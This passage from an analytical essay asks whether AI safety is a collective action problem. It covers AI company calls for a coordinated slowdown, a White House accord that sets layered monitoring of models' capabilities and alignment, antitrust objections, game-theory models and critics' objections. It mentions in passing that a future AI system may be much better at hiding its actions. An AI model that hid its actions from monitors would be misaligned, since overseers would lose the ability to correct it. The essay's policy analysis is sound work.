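Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz reports that he supports three bills that would further restrain China. Such measures could extend the American lead and leave more time for safety work. They could also make an agreement harder to reach, since a state that is far behind may race even if the leader pauses, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published three weeks before the company called for a way to pause, described staying ahead of China as "essential". Chinese officials who read it might reasonably conclude that Anthropic wanted a slowdown that kept China in second place.

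Berkowitz saw no sign in China of the alarm felt at the American companies. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were also catching up with the best American ones, according to 凤凰网. An evaluator inside a company can ask it to delay publishing such a model, but once it is published, the evaluator cannot monitor everyone who has downloaded it.

### Investors and the president

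In its draft share prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Martin argues in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the likely market reaction gives the companies a strong incentive not to slow down, even if they sincerely want to. AI shares fell after Amodei's essay was published.

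Amodei has argued that companies could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage. They could keep their positions relative to one another, but each would have to wait longer for the income from its next model, so investors could lose money even if nobody cheated. The effects would reach well beyond the companies because, according to 凤凰网, about 40% of the American stock market's value is tied to the prospects for AI.

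OpenAI has put off its public share sale until it can "make confident safety decisions", in Altman's words. This is some evidence that it will make sacrifices for safety, though Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

President Trump is a more immediate obstacle, because the agreements between companies and between countries both depend on the US government. He has resisted calls for new safety rules, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that his vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

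On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have a separate internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

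David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their calls for a slowdown were a political trick or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. The challenge was fair for steps a company can take alone, and Anthropic partly met it by delaying the training of its next model. But the companies had said they could not achieve an industry-wide limit alone, so the challenge was less fair on that point.

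Governments could also slow AI development without an agreement between companies. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Huamani and Chan that a coordinated slowdown was "highly unrealistic". She suggested that governments hold companies responsible for the risks they create and limit the electricity and water available to data centres.

### A safety pact or a cartel?

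Antitrust (competition) law restricts agreements in which rivals limit what they offer customers, and a joint slowdown could be such an agreement. Suppose three companies each spend $10 billion a year on faster upgrades, mainly to keep customers from leaving for the other two. If they all agree to halve this spending, each saves $5 billion a year and keeps its customers, who have to wait longer for better models. The companies would gain from this deal even if AI were perfectly safe, so their enthusiasm for a joint slowdown is weak evidence that safety requires one.

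In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". An exemption would remove the main legal protection against a cartel of AI companies. They instead propose a structure for safety talks that could be used until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would decide how fast the technology should advance. He told his rivals that the rules could not come from "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that an unregulated commercial race is dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing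 it down.

Not everyone thinks the request is cynical. An article in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. The writer wants policymakers to give such cooperation clearer protection.

Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, so he wants governments involved. Altman says that OpenAI does not need an exemption or new legislation before it works on safety. Both can be right, because a company can give evaluators access or test a model for longer without any agreement with its rivals, while a shared limit on the pace of development requires the companies to agree to hold back.

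A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid much of this dispute, because the companies would not have to make a deal with each other. Legislators could also hear from customers, smaller competitors and the public before choosing the limit. Amodei's November proposal is therefore easier to defend than a waiver, although it needs a Congress and a president willing to enact it.

### What the companies and governments have agreed

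Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so the leading American companies have not all made the same promises.

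On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a non-binding call for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

Measured against Amodei's three steps, progress by early December was as follows.

| Step | What has happened | What is missing |
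|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has said it will do the same | A law that requires them everywhere |
| Coordination in democratic countries | Companies have signed the White House accord and the Paris Call | Any limit on speed |
| Coordination with China | The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents | Any agreement on testing or speed |

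The hotline could matter more than it seems to, because governments that exchange accident reports may come to see the danger the same way. Still, none of these arrangements would stop a company that wanted to go faster.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Martin thinks the companies see their situation as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. But this is also true of a stag hunt, which differs from a prisoner's dilemma in that a company would slow down if it were certain that its rivals had done so.

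Anthropic has described both games in the same essay. It says it would expect to pause if others verifiably did so, which fits a stag hunt, but it also warns about quiet cheating, which fits a prisoner's dilemma. As the example with inspectors showed, a company can be in a prisoner's dilemma when cheating is easy to hide and in a stag hunt when it is not. Public statements are poor evidence of which game a company is in, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to slow down and would gladly promise to do the same.

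The situation among the leading American companies so far looks more like a stag hunt in which nobody has enough assurance that the others will cooperate. Their leaders describe the danger as severe, and some have made sacrifices that a company intent only on winning would avoid, such as Anthropic's delay. Amodei's change of mind since 2023 also fits the models in which a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt as the players come to see more danger. This judgement is tentative because no company has yet had proof that its rivals had slowed down.

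Relations between the United States and China look closer to a prisoner's dilemma. The Trump administration treats American dominance in AI as a prize. If Berkowitz is right about the mood in China, developers there see less reason to fear winning the race.

The clearest test of whether AI companies would keep to a slowdown without the threat of punishment would come after evaluators confirmed that every leading company had slowed down. If one then sped up, the temptation to cheat would be real. If they all held back, knowing that their rivals had slowed down would have been enough. The response to Anthropic's delay is a weaker test, because a rival that carries on may be doing so only because it doubts that anyone else will stop.

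Companies' attitudes to inspection may give an earlier clue. A company that only wants assurance that its rivals will slow down too should be willing to open its secret projects to evaluators if those rivals do the same, while one that hopes to cheat has a reason to keep some projects closed. Internal plans would be even better evidence. Evaluators with access similar to an employee's might learn whether a company that publicly favours a joint slowdown has also planned how to use the lead it would gain if only its rivals slowed down.

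## What are the objections to calling AI safety a collective action problem?

A joint slowdown would help only if competition makes companies take risks they would rather avoid. Some critics deny that competition has this effect. Others accept that it does but think calling AI safety a collective action problem does harm by excusing companies, provoking rivals or holding back useful technology.

### Do the companies simply disagree about the danger?

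Matthew Barnett made a strong case against the idea in May 2025, in a comment on the EA Forum post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*. The post said that everyone might privately think racing to AGI was madness, yet nobody wanted to be the one urging caution. Barnett replied that a factory can dump its waste on people downstream, but engineers and investors who build an unsafe AI will die with everyone else. The benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, also reach far beyond the company that gets there first. Each company therefore already has good reason to weigh the dangers and the benefits, in addition to the usual pressure from customers and courts. If companies seem to be racing, he argued, the cause is "epistemic, not game-theoretic", because they hold different opinions about how dangerous AI is and how much growth is worth.

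Amodei fears that badly behaved agents could soon take over the internet, while Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. People with such different beliefs would struggle to agree on what they were protecting.

But the people who decide to take a risk can share the danger and still bear only a small part of its cost. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a model early, at an added 0.1% risk of human extinction. If each of its 5,000 employees would want $10,000 to accept that risk, the cost to them is $50 million. The shareholders' expected loss is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. After both costs, the company is still almost $4 billion ahead. At the $1,000 a person used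 in the earlier example, the cost to everyone else on Earth is $8 trillion, so the employees and shareholders bear about 0.013% of the total.

Barnett's point about shared benefits complicates this example, because the company would be right to go ahead if the early release also brought outsiders more than $8 trillion in better medicine and cheaper goods. Whether companies move too fast or too slowly therefore depends on whether other people bear more of the danger or receive more of the benefit, which is partly a factual dispute.

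Competition can still cause a race among companies that see the danger clearly, as it does in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In 2026 several company heads asked for a limit on every company's pace, which a company happy with its own pace would have little reason to do. A would-be cartel might ask for the same thing, so the requests are not conclusive, but the evidence for a collective action problem is stronger than it was when Barnett wrote.

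Askell and colleagues wrote that responsible development is a collective action problem if companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society, and they believed that many would. A company that sees no danger doesn't meet that condition. To slow down, it needs evidence of the danger rather than assurances about its rivals.

Disagreement also creates a collective problem, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls the "unilateralist's curse". When any developer can act alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Suppose five developers all want what is best for humanity and are considering a release that would do harm. If each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If a majority had to approve the release, the chance would fall to about 6%. The five would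 do much better by deciding together, even though none of them is selfish or free riding.

### Would cooperation make AI safe?

A company with no rivals could still build an AI system that it could not control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says misalignment can happen "despite good human intentions" because of technical problems in specifying goals and training models. It classes competition and coordination failures as "risk amplifiers", which make other dangers worse. On this view, people who call AI safety a collective action problem mistake something that worsens the danger for its cause.

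Cooperation can give researchers more time to solve the technical problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing shortens the time available for alignment, draws money and staff away from safety research, and encourages secrecy. How much the extra time helps depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose researchers have a 20% chance each year of finding a method that works. If a race leaves them two years, they have a 36% chance of finding one in time. An agreement that gives them six years raises that chance to 74%. If the yearly chance is only 2%, the same agreement raises their chance of finding a method in time from 4% to 11%.

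In the harder case, an agreement to proceed carefully would achieve little. Developers would have to agree not to build the system at all until somebody had solved the problem. That would require more of each developer, and for longer, so technical difficulty may make an agreement harder to reach.

A technical solution to AI safety would not remove the need to cooperate. States will want AI that serves their own interests, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, and those that do not use it to accumulate power may lose influence to those that do. AI systems that did exactly what their governments wanted could still contribute to a catastrophe.

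The technical objection is still right about priorities. A treaty can create more time for alignment research, but a government that persuaded every developer to sign one and then spent nothing on that research would waste most of the time.

### Does the race excuse the racers?

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asked why the heads of the leading AI companies could not arrange a mutual pause. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all called AI a huge risk to humanity while building it. They are rich, powerful and clever, and she doubted that they were really trying. If the obstacle was the leader of China, she asked whether they could not contact him or had nothing to offer him.

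One objection is that a race is a convenient thing to blame. Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable* describes a common belief inside AI companies that if they do not build AGI, someone less responsible will. Arbel and Tokson warn in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the race gives companies that neglect safety "a convenient alibi".

Companies neglect some safety work for reasons that have little to do with competition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists corporate indifference separately from coordination failure, and reproduces a safety index from summer 2025 that graded seven companies on their preparedness for extreme risks from future AI. The highest grade was a D, which went to Anthropic. Writing a credible plan for controlling such systems would hardly make a company fall behind its rivals, so competition is a weak excuse for not having one.

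Philosophers have argued over a similar excuse in climate ethics. In *Responsibility in the Commons*, Vogel (2015) recounts Dale Jamieson's argument that people usually think of responsibility in terms of one individual harming another. Climate change does not fit that pattern, because everyone causes the harm together.

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, concluded that no defensible moral principle obliges individuals to reduce their emissions. His example is someone who drives a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday just for fun. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change, and nobody can trace a storm or a flood to it. It is like pouring a quart of water into a river that is already flooding. In his view, the driver's duty is to get governments to act, and the driver can campaign for a ban on Sunday driving while still enjoying the drive. A company that keeps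 building AI while calling for regulation could make the same defense.

Sinnott-Armstrong's critics reply that each emission adds a little to the expected harm, even if nobody can identify the victim, and that people can be responsible for harm they foresee as well as harm they intend. His argument may also prove too much, because it seems to excuse citizens who never write to a politician. One person's letter is about as unlikely to change the climate as one person's drive. The philosopher Budolfson rejects Sinnott-Armstrong's arguments but defends a related principle, which, properly understood, is that nobody has to do something they know would be both burdensome and futile.

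Even if Sinnott-Armstrong is right about the driver, a frontier developer is in a different position. One person in a high-emitting country produces roughly one two-billionth of the world's carbon dioxide each year. In the earlier example of ten developers that each run an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, one developer that stops lowers the total risk by 1.7 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, stopping would save about 133 million lives in expectation. Stopping would be costly, but it would be futile only if the remaining developers became dangerous enough to cancel the benefit. Unlike a driver, a developer may also be able to cause the catastrophe alone.

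Some in the industry also fail to meet the one duty that Sinnott-Armstrong leaves in place. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Someone who pays to defeat a common rule cannot then use its absence to excuse the risks they take.

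Commenters on *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* disagreed about what a country or company is obliged to do when others will not hold back. The executive director of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt, wrote that everyone has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever others do. Carl Shulman made the common objection that a country pausing alone would lose some of its lead, and so have less time for safety work. Another commenter, Larks, replied that the rival might pause too, or use its new lead to be more careful. Shulman thought both outcomes were possible but less likely.

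The best reply to Grace is what happened after she wrote in April. The leaders she named endorsed some form of slowdown in September, but by December they still had no common limit on speed, because they needed inspections, legal permission and an answer to China. A new set of chief executives would face the same difficulty. But explaining why people are tempted does not excuse them for giving in. The companies also differ in how much danger they create and in what they have done to get common rules, so we can't apportion blame with a model that treats them as identical players.

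### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of describing AI development as a race and the risks of an actual race. These risks included cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other descriptions that would encourage people to work together.

Arbel and Tokson explain how a security dilemma could make the description come true, with each side seeing the other's investment as a threat and investing more in response.

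In the RAND model's stag hunt, a small loss of trust might be enough to start a race. With the figures used earlier, a country holds back only if it is more than 53% sure that its rival will. A government that puts the chance at 60% holds back. If speeches and newspaper advertisements persuade it that the chance is only 50%, it accelerates, which gives its rival good reason to accelerate too. In a prisoner's dilemma, such talk would make no difference, because both countries would race anyway. This objection is therefore strongest if, as some writers argue, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

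Transformer's article, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes a lot of talk about an AI race. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, the head of Scale AI, a company with large defence contracts, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the "AI War".

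The Chinese government's public plans do not fit this picture well. Its main AI strategy focuses on spreading AI through industry and never mentions AGI, and in its latest five-year plan it promises only to explore ways of developing AGI. It has not made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state AGI project would need. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar assessment that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

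Talk of a race may already have done damage. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening of the American AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is a single remark relayed by an American researcher, but it fits the mechanism that Arbel and Tokson describe.

They also deny that the race has a finish line. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. If rivals catch up that quickly, the leader gains little by hurrying and may even speed them up by showing what works. AI that improves itself could be an exception, but Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of chips and electricity to slow the leader even then.

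Other observers think the race is real. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers (Ferguson (2026)). Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy. The heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI, although their companies have invested far less in it than American ones. And if a government's published plan doesn't mention AGI, that is only weak evidence that the government isn't pursuing it, since it would not announce a secret project.

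On balance, the objection is much stronger for relations between the United States and China than for the American companies, which clearly do compete. It also applies more to people who want to win a race than to those who want to end one. Verity Harding, formerly head of policy at DeepMind, called the idea of a winner-takes-all arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. A collective action problem, properly described, is a reason to negotiate, but calling it hopeless gives each side the same reason to race that arms-race enthusiasts give.

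### What if there is too much restraint?

A shared resource can also go to waste because nobody gets to use it. In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller called this the "tragedy of the anticommons". He noticed that many shops in Moscow stood empty after the fall of communism while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Many bodies held rights over each shop and any of them could block its use, so traders found it easier to set up a kiosk than to get everyone's consent.

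The five developers in the earlier example could create an anticommons if each had a veto. Suppose they are considering a release that would do good, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 67%. Requiring unanimous consent would therefore block a good release as often as letting each developer act alone would allow a harmful one. A majority vote would give the wrong result about 6% of the time in either case.

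Delaying advanced AI could also cause deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. To save more of the 8 billion people alive today than would die because of it, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8 billion). If AI could prevent all 60 million deaths, the threshold would be 0.75 points. A year's delay might easily lower the risk that much if it were spent on successful safety research, but not if it were spent on paperwork.

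Incentives can also favour too much caution. A politician who blocks a risky product may get credit for preventing an accident, while the patients it would have helped are scattered around the world and may never know they missed out. This too is an externality, but it works in the opposite direction from the one that worries most AI safety researchers.

American companies make a version of the anticommons argument when they complain about having to follow a different AI law in every state. If a company cannot build a separate model for each state, the strictest state in effect sets the rule for all. But so far states have few vetoes, since the California and New York laws require plans and reports, not permission to release a model.

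Restraint also does not have to apply to every kind of AI. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* recommends a proposal by Anthony Aguirre to avoid only systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in only one narrow field, so medical researchers could keep using it. Some benefits might still require AGI, and people might die waiting for them. But people can end a delay that turns out to be a mistake, whereas extinction is permanent.

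Heller's idea is therefore a good argument against giving every interested party a veto, but a poor one against setting a single, clear limit on the most dangerous systems and having one body decide on exceptions.

### Disasters without precedent

A world with one government and one AI company would have no race, but its leaders might still ignore the danger. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, CSER's summary of a lecture by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, defines its title phrase as the misperception and mismanagement of rare catastrophic risks. In an ordinary tragedy of the commons, users can see the damage and may learn from experience to act together. People can't learn this way from a disaster that has never happened and might leave no survivors.

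People tend to judge a danger by the examples they can remember, so a danger with no examples seems remote. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites as an example the political scientist James Fearon, who asked how anyone could usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. The paper replies that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, as viruses were before modern medicine. It also argues that states behave as if deterrence will work forever because no nuclear war has happened since 1945, and that early success in aligning AI could make people just as complacent.

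Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, suggests that the public usually worries more than experts about familiar dangers, but that experts worry more about rare catastrophes. AI does not fit this pattern neatly. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In another poll, from October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. However, answering a poll takes little effort and does not show that people would vote on the issue or pay more for safer products.

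AI also provides more warnings than an asteroid would. The July break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, but the heads of rival companies were calling for a slowdown within two months. People can learn from such accidents, though the lessons may not prepare them for a system that is much better at hiding its actions.

Neglect and free riding can make each other worse. In the LessWrong model, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, two sides are in a stag hunt when the chance of doom is above 10%. Suppose the true chance is 20%, but leaders put it at 2% because nothing like it has ever happened. They will then act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma and refuse an agreement that would benefit them both, so a psychological error will look like an ordinary conflict of interests.

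Wiener's objection is compatible with free riding, but it weakens the case for waiting to learn. He argues that the inability to learn from experience is a better reason than uncertainty for acting in advance. He also warns that careless precautions can create new catastrophic risks. For example, a pause could hand the lead to a more reckless developer.

### One description, opposite policies

Barnett disputes that AI safety is a collective action problem, saying that companies' interests are already close to everyone else's. The technical and psychological objections concern how much of AI safety the description covers, since a developer without rivals could still build something it did not understand or ignore a danger it had never seen. Heller's anticommons is compatible with the description and affects only the choice of remedy. The complaint that companies use the race as an excuse is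 also compatible with the description.

People draw opposite conclusions about regulation from the description of AI safety as a collective action problem. In his Clemson News article, Juvshik argues that governments need the power to fine companies, shut down experiments and, in extreme cases, bring criminal charges, because voluntary restraint invites free riding. Senator Ted Cruz also assumes that rivals will not wait, but concludes that America should "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening its developers with European rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the second conclusion the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that officials and companies use it strategically to limit regulation at home and reduce international agreements to statements of principle.

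Neither policy follows just from describing AI safety as a collective action problem. Juvshik's also requires inspectors who can find violations and foreign rivals who will accept similar rules, while Cruz's requires that the winner can control what it builds. If one of these assumptions is false, the policy that depends on it fails, but the collective action problem remains.

A policy can be useful even if the description used to justify it is wrong. If Barnett were right that companies take risks only because they underestimate them, a compulsory safety test by outsiders would still be useful because it could correct the mistake. It would also help with a technical flaw that a well-meaning developer had missed. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* recommends a mix of solutions at different scales because no single type is likely to solve every problem. The case for a joint limit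 on the speed of development depends much more on the collective action argument, since a company that was neither racing nor tempted to race could slow down without its rivals' consent.
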